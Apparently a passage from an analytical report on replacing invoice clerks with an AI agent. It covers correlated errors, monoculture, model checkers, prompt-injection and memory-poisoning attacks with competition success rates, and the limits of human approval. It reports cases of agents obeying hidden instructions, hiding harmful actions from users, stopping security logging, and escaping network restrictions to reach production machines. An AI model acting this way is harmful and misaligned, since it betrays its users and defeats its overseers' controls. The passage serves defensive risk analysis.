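Even that advantage has limits. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people make correlated errors because they share a culture, biases and information. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with a foreign accent. The ten clerks learned from the same manual and perhaps the same trainer, use the same accounting software, and are all rushed at the end of the month.

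The variance formula shows how much this matters. The table keeps the correlation among each clerk's own errors at 0.05 and adds a correlation between the errors of different clerks.

| Correlation between different clerks | Standard deviation of the office's daily errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 |
| 0.01 | 12.2 |
| 0.02 | 15.4 |
| 0.05 | 22.5 |

The agent's standard deviation was 15.9. If the correlation between clerks is above about 0.022, the clerks' counts vary more than the agent's, and the clerks also make twice as many errors. So the argument that the agent makes bad days worse depends on this correlation, which few offices will have measured. A company with old records could estimate it by checking whether clerks tended to have bad days at the same time.

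Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, well below the models' 0.77. But that research used different questions and may have defined error differently, so the real gap may be smaller.

Spiro also found that, on questions that closed before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters most overestimated the chance of an event on largely the same topics as the models did (a correlation of 0.87, though across only five topics). Spiro suggests that the models picked up these biases from what people had written. If that is right, replacing clerks with a model may remove much of their noise but leave the biases they share.

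### When many companies use the same model

Agents' errors can also be correlated across companies. If thousands of companies use the same model to process invoices, all of a small supplier's customers may pay late in the same month because the model mishandles the supplier's unusual invoice layout.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

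Suppose the algorithm overrates two weak candidates and puts them at the top. If both firms use it, they hire both. If the second firm has its own list, it has a fresh chance to avoid the mistake. The theorem needs two conditions:

- When two equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is still better on average than its second choice.
- The firm that chooses second does better, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate list.

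Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own lists are, some more accurate algorithm will always leave them worse off. Each firm gains by using it whatever the other does, but they hire better people on average if neither uses it. Similarly, a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

The effect is fragile and often small. It occurs when the algorithm is only a little better than the firms' own judgment, and a much better algorithm helps everyone. In one example with three candidates, the loss was about 4%. In another with three firms, each got 0.551 instead of 0.552. Some common ways of modelling errors break the first condition, and under one of them, sharing a list makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which studies a different hiring market, concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

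Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés and job descriptions, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently at random. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been unsuited to the job. The researchers also used human ratings to judge who was hired. By that measure, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model and best when they used each developer's latest model. The latest models were more alike than a random selection, but their accuracy mattered more than variety.

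The theorem barely applies to the invoice office, because its clerks don't compete for the best invoices. But it shows that a tool can be better for each user and still leave them worse off as a group. A company can't detect that kind of harm by testing an agent only on its own invoices.

### One error, one repair

There is also a good case for errors that cluster. They are easier to find, and one correction can remove them all.

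Suppose a reviewer checks 50 random invoices from each day's 1,000. The reviewer has a 94% chance of finding at least one error on the agent's bad day, when 55 payments are wrong, and a 39% chance on a typical day with the clerks, when 10 are wrong. The agent's errors are also quicker to fix if all 55 have the same cause. The clerks' 10 errors may each have a different cause, which would have to be found separately.

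The philosopher Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan, who had earlier helped prove the 2021 theorem, make a similar point about hiring. If every firm uses the same algorithm, discrimination may be easier to detect and stop, because the outcomes follow directly from that algorithm's ranking. With many algorithms, the outcomes also depend on how the algorithms interact and which firm hires first. Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose.

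They also suggest a way to keep the benefits of variety. In their simulations, firms hired the best candidates when they all used one algorithm that averaged many independent estimates. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did worse. But they doubt that firms could always afford to pay for so many estimates. The simulations also assumed that the estimates' errors were independent, which may not be true of language models.

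In an office, clustered errors are an advantage only if somebody looks in time, and the longer detection takes, the more payments go out before anyone notices. The reviewer finds nothing on ten days out of eleven, so a manager may decide that the reviews are a waste of money. A new instruction that fixes one supplier's invoices also applies to every other supplier the same day, so the company should test it on old invoices first. Uniformity also helps attackers, since a trick that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on all of them.

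Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that it discourages exploration. They simulated people choosing repeatedly between two options of unknown quality, always taking the one that had done better so far. If everyone saw everyone else's results, an unlucky start could lead them all to abandon the better option permanently. Separate groups that didn't share results identified the better option more often. Ten clerks resemble those separate groups. If one of them starts phoning suppliers about odd invoices and catches a fraud, the others may copy the idea, whereas a company whose agent handles every invoice the same way has no other methods to compare.

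### AI models as checkers

Many companies will want a second agent to check the first. How much it helps depends on which errors it misses:

errors left = agent's error rate × share of its errors that the checker misses

Suppose an agent pays 2% of invoices wrongly, or 20 in 1,000. These figures are invented.

| Share of errors the checker misses | Error rate after checking | Wrong payments per 1,000 |
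|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 2 |
| 60% | 1.2% | 12 |

The same checker could produce both rows. It might miss only 10% of errors in a test where people typed in wrong amounts and account numbers at random, but 60% of the agent's real errors, because it misreads the same rules and layouts as the agent. A company that relied on the test would expect two wrong payments per 1,000 and get 12.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated the problem by using one model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key for other models. The judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. As a result, it overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same developer. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. If a model graded the test behind the office's 0.5% figure, the agent's true error rate could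 be higher.

Choosing a checker from another developer may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two answers is better and found that judges from different developers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. It proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges whose errors are known to coincide.

A vote among several models has the same weakness. If three agents each got 2% of invoices wrong independently, a majority would be wrong on only about 0.12%. In the test of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Even a unanimous vote can be wrong. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models on medical questions, and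 in many of the groups' high-risk errors, all three gave the same wrong answer.

Disagreement between agents is more useful than agreement. If two agents read different account numbers from an invoice, at least one is wrong, and the company can hold the payment until someone has checked the invoice. The company shouldn't stop checking just because the agents agree.

A cheaper idea is to run the same agent twice. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied when this can work, using programs that learn from examples to sort cases into two classes. Several copies may all fail on a case because of unlucky random choices during training. Making those choices afresh can then help a great deal, and under certain conditions the chance that every copy fails shrinks exponentially with the number of copies. But the copies may also fail because the examples lacked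 something. If a type of case makes up a share s of all cases, then:

chance that N examples contain none of that type = (1 − s)ᴺ

If a type of invoice occurs once in 1,000, a set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none. In that case, models trained on the set can't learn about that type, however many copies there are. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 4,600 examples. Cohen and colleagues warn that redundant models provide "false security" on such cases unless independent data support them.

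Their proofs concern training, and the office would buy a model that is already trained, but the distinction between the two causes is still useful. In the test of estimates, repeated answers from one model varied almost independently around a shared error. A second run could catch a digit that the agent misread by chance, but not a tax rule missing from the instructions, because both runs use the same instructions.

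So the company may gain more from a checker that uses different information than from one that only has a different name. Ordinary software that compares the account number on an invoice with past payments isn't prone to the same errors as a language model, and it costs almost nothing to run. Where only a model or a person can do the check, the company should test the checker on mistakes the agent has made. It can collect these from the trial and from suppliers' complaints, and mix them with correct payments so the checker can't score well by rejecting everything.

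## What attackers can reach when an agent runs the process

Most of the wrong payments so far were accidents, but an attacker can cause one deliberately and choose the invoice, the amount and the day. The agent's 0.5% error rate is little help in estimating this risk because it applies to ordinary invoices, not ones designed to fool an agent.

### The ways in, step by step

Criminals already target clerks by sending them forged invoices, posing as suppliers or managers, offering them bribes and stealing their passwords. Replacing the clerks with an agent prevents some of these attacks, leaves others possible and allows new ones.

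| Step | Attack on a clerk | Attack on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the invoice | Send a forgery, or a link that steals a password | Send the same forgery, or hide an instruction in the email or PDF |
| Match it to an order | Bribe the clerk to ignore a mismatch | Tamper with the tool that looks up orders |
| Check the bank details | Pose as the supplier and hope the clerk doesn't phone | Pose as the supplier, or plant a false account number in the agent's memory |
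| Approve | Pose as a manager in a hurry | Write text that looks like a manager's approval |
| Pay | Log in with a stolen password | Use the agent's stolen access key |

The easiest attack on the agent may be an old one that requires no knowledge of AI. The attacker sends a change of bank details from a supplier's hacked mailbox. Without the clerks' phone call to stop the change, the agent updates the database, finds that the next invoice matches and pays it.

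An agent doesn't tire, and it has no debts, no grudge against the company and no family to threaten. But people still write its instructions and manage its account. A bribed administrator can divert any of the 5,000 invoices the agent handles each day, compared with some of the 100 a bribed clerk handles.

Promises and threats can also work on an agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to fool agents with planted text. Attempts that offered the agent a reward or threatened it with punishment succeeded 4.0% of the time, one of the three highest success rates among 27 strategies.

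An agent's components give attackers new ways in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that a tool can send instructions back to the model along with its results. They add that attackers may publish malicious tools under names similar to those of genuine ones, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. An office that adds a free currency converter to its agent is therefore trusting whoever wrote the converter.

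When an agent has memory, an attack can still affect it after it has finished with the email that carried the attack. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia explains that an attacker can plant a false fact in an assistant's memory once, and the assistant may act on it weeks later in an unrelated task. He adds that so far mostly researchers have demonstrated this, so companies have some time to prepare.

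An agent proves its identity to other software with a key or token, a string of characters that works like a password. A thief who copies it can act as the agent without having to fool the model. A clerk's stolen password is dangerous too, but its misuse is easier to notice. Fifty false payments would increase a clerk's usual 100 a day by 50%, but an agent's usual 5,000 by only 1%.

If the company splits the work among several agents, attackers may also be able to reach them through the messages they send one another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent doing a browsing task could reach a message board full of requests to do improper things, such as disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, followed them in 52% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behaviour, so 52% isn't the rate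 to expect in ordinary use.

### How text becomes an instruction

Anyone can attempt a prompt injection without breaking into the office's systems, by emailing an invoice that contains instructions for the agent. A person looking at the invoice may not see those instructions.

The agent may obey because a language model takes in the company's instructions, the email, the invoice and the database results as one sequence of text, and works out what to do from the whole. Developers mark which part came from whom and train the model to give the company's instructions priority, but this learned tendency can fail when the text is unusual enough.

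Gilles Walbrou of the security firm DataDome compares this weakness to one that databases once had, in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate the two inside a language model.

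The separation is even harder in the office's work because honest invoices also contain instructions, such as "Pay within 30 days" or "deduct last month's overpayment". A filter that rejected every instruction from outside would reject most invoices. The agent should follow some of these requests and ignore others, but it can't tell which from the wording alone, because that depends on who has the right to ask for what.

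An agent may warn its user about an attack too late to stop it. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, researchers at Salt Labs emailed a hidden instruction to Manus, a commercial agent. Manus identified the instruction as malicious and told the user, but the researchers concluded that it had been trying to follow the instruction until a security mechanism interrupted it. When they disguised the text, Manus ran their code before notifying the user. The code was harmless, and Manus no longer has this flaw.

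Developers don't claim to have solved prompt injection in general. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* calls it "far from a solved problem". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that a complete solution may never come.

### The confused deputy

An outsider with no access to a company's account may be able to get money out of it by sending an invoice that tricks the agent reading it into making a transfer. Security specialists call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using its authority on their behalf.

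The six agencies illustrate this with an organisation that uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and deal with vendors. To avoid friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and that nobody considered risky. The attacker uses the tool to send the agent carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have approved directly.

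When an attacker manipulates a procurement agent into approving a payment, no alarm sounds and the logs look legitimate. They accurately show that the agent approved the payment using its own valid identity and a permission it really had. They don't show who wanted the payment, so an auditor looking for intruders would find none.

If a clerk sends a fraudulent payment, an investigator can ask why, and the clerk might describe an urgent call from someone claiming to be the finance director. An agent's explanation is less dependable because the attacker's text may have influenced the explanation as well as the payment. The company would have a better chance of tracing the fraud if it recorded which email, document or tool result the agent read just before each payment.

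Attackers can also target the logs. Adrien Merveille of Check Point, which sells security products, told Clubic about an attack on a firm he did not name. The firm's agents searched its security logs for signs of attack. He said hackers hid an instruction in a part of their web traffic that the agents would read, and an agent stopped recording the hackers until another hidden message told it to resume. The six agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to logs, as does the Canadian guide.

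### How often planted instructions work

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Each attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, and had to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In nearly every scenario, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final reply to its user also gave no sign of that action. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its reply gave no sign of it. Attempts succeeded more often against agents that used tools, as the office's agent does, than against agents that wrote code.

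*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition that collected about 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. When the organisers reran a selection of the attacks, ten tries were enough to break most models nearly every time.

Developers now publish such rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table takes its results for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from Anthropic. The results for GPT-6 Astra and a second set for Sol come from OpenAI. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competitions, supplied most of the attacks.

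| Model | Test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Strong attacks chosen by Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Tasks done through a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 1,130 Gray Swan attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same 1,130 attacks | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 Gray Swan attacks | – | 27.0% in 15 |
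| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | The same 1,810 attacks | – | 8.5% in 15 |

Only rows from the same test are comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the larger set of attacks than on the smaller one, so 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra don't show that Opus 5 is four times as hard to fool. In addition, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while OpenAI tested Astra with them.

Still, newer models are clearly better at resisting attacks. On the same test, attacks on Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5, succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time. A company relying on last winter's figures may overestimate the risk from a current model, or underestimate it if its supplier still runs an old one.

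Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. It therefore also tested Opus 5 against attack software that had learned from earlier models on the same 40 coding tasks, with 200 attempts at each. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 tasks. The second figure is more worrying because an attacker needs only one weak task. With detectors that inspect incoming text, the number of tasks with a successful attack fell to four.

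In Anthropic's browser test, with the company's full safeguards on and ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, no attack succeeded against Opus 5. That is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real ones, it would be statistically compatible with a weakness in up to about 2.3% of real scenarios.

### How often staff fall for phishing

The closest measurement for people is a phishing test, in which an employer sends its staff fake malicious emails and counts the clicks. William Gordon and colleagues reported in JAMA Network Open in 2019 that staff at six American healthcare institutions clicked on 14.2% of nearly three million such emails.

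In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues tested more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health with ten simulated phishing emails over eight months. About 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. More than half of the employees had clicked at least once by the end, so people, like agents, look much weaker when an attacker can keep trying.

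The 14.2% and Opus 5's 0.2% measure different things, so they don't show that a clerk is 71 times as easy to fool. The 14.2% counts clicks, and many people who click would still refuse to type in a password or change a supplier's bank details. The agent tests count only completed harmful actions. But the attackers in the competition could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which Dziemian and colleagues say makes their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Someone writing to the office from outside would know much less. Both figures therefore probably exaggerate the danger, by unknown amounts.

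The trial that gives clerks and the agent the same invoices could produce comparable figures, as long as the planted fakes include attacks aimed at each.

### What repeated attempts add up to

For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose each clerk falls for a fraudulent message 3% of the time and the agent 1% of the time. These rates are invented.

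| | Attempts | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| Ten clerks, one message each | 10 | 26% |
| Agent, ten messages | 10 | 10% |
| Agent, 100 messages | 100 | 63% |
| Ten clerks, ten messages each | 100 | 95% |

For the same number of attempts, the agent is safer. It becomes the easier target only if the attacker can try more often, and there is some reason to expect that. If each clerk has a 20% chance of reporting a suspicious message, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will, and the office can then warn everyone before the next batch. One hundred poisoned invoices would be 2% of the agent's daily work at full volume, and an agent that ignores them and processes the rest may never mention them.

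The company can have the agent hold every invoice that contains a suspected injection and alert a person instead of staying silent. The attacker may then get only a few attempts before someone blocks the sender.

Real attempts aren't independent either. If they were, the 4.7% success rate for one attempt on Opus 4.5 would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Attacks on some tasks seem to fail nearly every time, so repeating them helps little. The formula therefore overstates how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts, and the 63% calculated for the office should be read as a high estimate for an agent with a 1% failure rate.

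### One attack, many copies

Dependence also helps the attacker. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is an average over all attempts, most of which were useless. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. An attacker who has found such an attack therefore has a much better than 0.5% chance of success when reusing it on that model.

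An attacker can also look for a message that fools a company's invoice agent without sending any to the company. Anyone can rent the same model, build an imitation of the agent and practise on it, and the company won't see the failed attempts. Attackers can't do this with a particular clerk, because they have no copy of the clerk to practise on. The imitation agent will be imperfect, because outsiders don't know the office's instructions or tools.

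An attacker can probably reuse the same text against every copy of an agent, because the copies make correlated errors, whereas a con artist on the phone has to persuade each clerk separately. Anthropic points out that one piece of text on a public webpage or in a shared document can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker having to choose a victim.

Switching to another developer's model offers only partial protection. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had already worked and tried them on 15 models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A company that uses a weaker model as its backup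 therefore gains little protection from an attacker who can defeat its main model.

### Breaches through agents

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An outsider could email an employee a message containing hidden instructions, and when the employee later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot could send internal information to the outsider. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it knew of no affected customers.

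Salesloft Drift is a chat agent for sales websites. Its customers connect it to Salesforce, where they keep records about their own clients. In August 2025, attackers used Drift's stolen access tokens to copy those records. Google's researchers estimated that the theft potentially affected more than 700 organisations. The attackers had got into Salesloft's code storage months earlier and from there reached the systems that held the tokens.

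The attackers did not have to fool the agent because they had its tokens. Salesforce received requests from an application that its customers had approved, so the activity looked normal. Any connected software could have leaked its tokens this way, with or without AI. But agents are useful largely because they connect to many systems, so companies that adopt them will have more tokens to protect.

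More recent attacks have used programmers' tools. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, produced with the security organisation OWASP, two waves of self-spreading malware moved through shared software packages in May and June 2026. The first wave compromised more than 170 packages and reached the devices of two OpenAI employees. The malware exploited settings files for AI coding assistants such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, which gave it more chances to run. It also exploited ordinary weaknesses in development systems.

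### Do narrow permissions contain the damage?

Many security specialists would reply that the company should assume someone will fool the agent, and limit what a fooled agent can do. Holding the agent to least privilege limits what one attack can reach. Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no single person or agent can complete it.

Suppose an attacker makes 100 independent attempts to fool the office's agent, and a successful attempt lets the attacker take $2 million before anyone notices. The company could switch to a model that is ten times as hard to fool, or it could keep the model and have the payment software send no more than $20,000 in total to bank accounts that no person has confirmed.

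| | Chance of success | Most the attacker can take | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent as it is | 63% | $2,000,000 | $1,270,000 |
| Model ten times as hard to fool | 9.5% | $2,000,000 | $190,000 |
| Same model, limited payments | 63% | $20,000 | $12,700 |

The limit reduces risk far more than the better model does, and its effect doesn't depend on the accuracy of a test of the model. That matters because efforts to make models harder to fool may not work. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and suggests that large collections of attacks may contain the same one many times.

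The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separating duties by giving agents distinct roles, such as a reader and an actuator (the agent that acts). In the office, the reading agent would open emails but have no access to payments. It would fill in a form with a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, and ordinary software would check those against the order before a paying agent saw them. The form would have no field that could carry an instruction hidden in the email to the paying agent. If the paying agent also read the original email, the same instruction could fool both agents despite their separate roles.

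These measures take away some of what made the agent attractive. Suppose 2% of invoices come from new suppliers or carry changed bank details, and a person has to spend ten minutes confirming each one. That takes a little over three hours a day at the old volume. At full volume, which is five times higher, it takes nearly 17 hours, enough work for about two full-time clerks, or a fifth of the old staff.

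A less obvious drawback of the narrow form is that it also excludes useful information. It keeps out planted instructions by keeping out everything unexpected, including the "COPY" stamp that would have prevented a double payment in the earlier example, or a supplier's note that half the goods are still on their way. Each added free-text field gives the agent more information but also gives an attacker a place to put instructions. The company could send invoices with such notes to a person, but that would take more staff hours.

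Filters that search for malicious text can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes even more. In the research that Zorz reports, an agent with one such filter completed only about 16% of its users' tasks while under attack. An attacker who can't steal anything from such an agent may still be able to stop it working, which could prevent an office from paying its suppliers.

Limits also work only if the agent can't get around them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills escaped their network restrictions, found exposed credentials and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, according to SC Media. An invoice agent would have little reason to attempt anything similar, because its task is very different. Even so, a spending limit written into its instructions is only text that the model may not follow. The payment software or the bank has to enforce the limit,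 and the agent's account must not be able to change it.

Permissions can't remove the power that the job requires. If an agent pays suppliers, a dishonest supplier who is already on the confirmed list can still send inflated bills, and can hide an instruction in one to skip the comparison with the order. Software that compares the amounts would stop that where an order exists. But electricity, legal fees and emergency repairs often have no order with a fixed price, and for those the clerks used to ask the department whether the bill looked right.

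## What human approval can and cannot restore

An approval step before each payment could bring that question back. How well it makes up for losing the clerks depends on what the approver sees and how many payments they have to judge.

### Approving is not the same as doing

When a clerk paid an invoice, they opened the email, found the order, looked up the supplier, and noticed odd things along the way. An approver receives only the agent's result, such as "Hartley Ltd, $4,200, matches order, bank details confirmed". Unless the approver opens the invoice, everything they know about it comes from the agent. If the agent misread the account number, the request contains the wrong number, and if it left out a "COPY" stamp, the approver doesn't learn about it.

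Approvers also see very few errors. At the agent's error rate of 0.5%, someone who approved every request without reading it would be right 99.5% of the time. They might not hear about a mistake until a supplier complained weeks later, and in the meantime they would come to believe that reading the invoices is a waste of time.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that engineers automate a task because they think the operator is unreliable, then rely on the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. They also lose skills they no longer use, although the cases left to them are the hardest. The comparison with approvers isn't exact, because they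 at least have to respond to every request.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or recommends instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. It can lead an approver to overlook a changed bank account because the agent didn't flag it, or to approve a payment even though the invoice on screen shows a different account number.

Expertise only partly helps reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%. An approver who sees only an agent's summary has less to go on than these radiologists,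 who could see the images.

### What it costs to approve everything

Suppose an approver spends two minutes on each invoice, long enough to open it and compare it with the order, and can do this for 7.5 hours a day.

| | 1,000 invoices a day | 5,000 invoices a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of review | 33 | 167 |
| Approvers needed | Between 4 and 5 | About 22 |

To approve all 5,000 invoices, the company would need more than twice as many approvers as the ten clerks it replaced. Paying that many invoices by hand would have taken 50 clerks, so the agent would still save work, but probably far less than the company hoped. If one person had to approve all 5,000, they would have 5.4 seconds for each.

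The company can also work out what it pays for each error caught:

hours of review per error caught = minutes per review ÷ (60 × error rate × share of errors caught)

If approvers catch half the agent's errors, they spend about 13 hours reviewing invoices for each error they catch. At $40 an hour, the review is worth its cost if the average wrong payment loses the company more than about $530. Each catch becomes more expensive if the agent makes fewer errors, because approvers have to read more correct invoices to find a wrong one. With an error rate of 0.05%, each catch would take 133 hours.

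### How people answer an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that people stop paying close attention when they have to approve so many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

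People rarely refuse a single command from an agent, but that doesn't prove they are careless, because most commands are harmless. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected 39% of the plans. People may find a plan easier to judge because they know what they wanted, and rejecting one may be a way to ask for changes.

Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

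Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with that automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, whereas an employee who approves a fraudulent payment may have to explain it. Still, the drop over a session is a bad sign for the office, where an approver who spends two minutes per invoice gets through 50 in less than two hours. If approvers reviewing the full volume caught only 13.6% of the agent's 25 daily errors, they would stop three or four a day and spend about 49 hours of review on each error stopped.

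Users also avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions. More experienced users give it more freedom, and some of them may have learned which tasks are safe to leave to it. An office shouldn't let its approvers turn off the requests, because one of them could remove the control for the whole company by ticking a box.

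### When output doubles

Approvers may start out careful and then fall behind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. Developers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

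Pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention, and the extra work exceeded it. Part of the decline in human review was deliberate, because late in the period the company began letting software approve some changes.

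Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. One explanation is that the missing reviews would have caught little. Another is that these measures miss faults that nobody has found yet. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. In an office, a payment to the wrong account could also stay hidden until the real supplier asked for the money.

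Data from public software projects are less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after an adjustment for who contributed the changes, so it may have more to do with the contributors than with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI closed without explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than even core members did.

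### What the agents do in the meantime

A careful approver can also answer too late. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents run a software project and people join in. Four team members who had not designed the system tried it. While they read a summary or considered a decision, the agents carried on with other work, and another agent with enough authority over the decision could settle it before the person answered.

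A prototype trial with four colleagues can't show how often this happens, but the same fault could occur in an office. Suppose one agent sends an invoice for approval, and a second agent, which handles urgent bills, finds the same invoice unpaid and pays it. The approver then refuses a payment that has already been made. To prevent this, the payment software has to lock the invoice itself until the approver decides, so that no agent can pay it by another route.

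In the prototype, people could pause all the agents while deciding what to do, but this slowed the whole organisation to human speed. Du and colleagues mention alternatives such as waiting only for irreversible actions, setting deadlines, or letting another authorised member proceed after a timeout. If payments were approved automatically after a timeout, they would go through whenever the approver was off sick. IMDA instead recommends denying the action by default when the human supervisor can't be reached.

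### Which payments a person should see

The company could review a random 5% of payments, or only those that are large or go to an account no person has confirmed. Suppose the second group makes up 3% of payments and an approver spends ten minutes on each, enough for a phone call.

| At 5,000 invoices a day | Reviews | Hours | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 5,000 | 167 | Those the summary doesn't reveal, and those a tired approver lets through |
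| Random 5% | 250 | 8 | Rare ones, including most single frauds |
| Large payments and unconfirmed accounts | 150 | 25 | Small ones that repeat, and inflated bills from known suppliers that stay under the limit |

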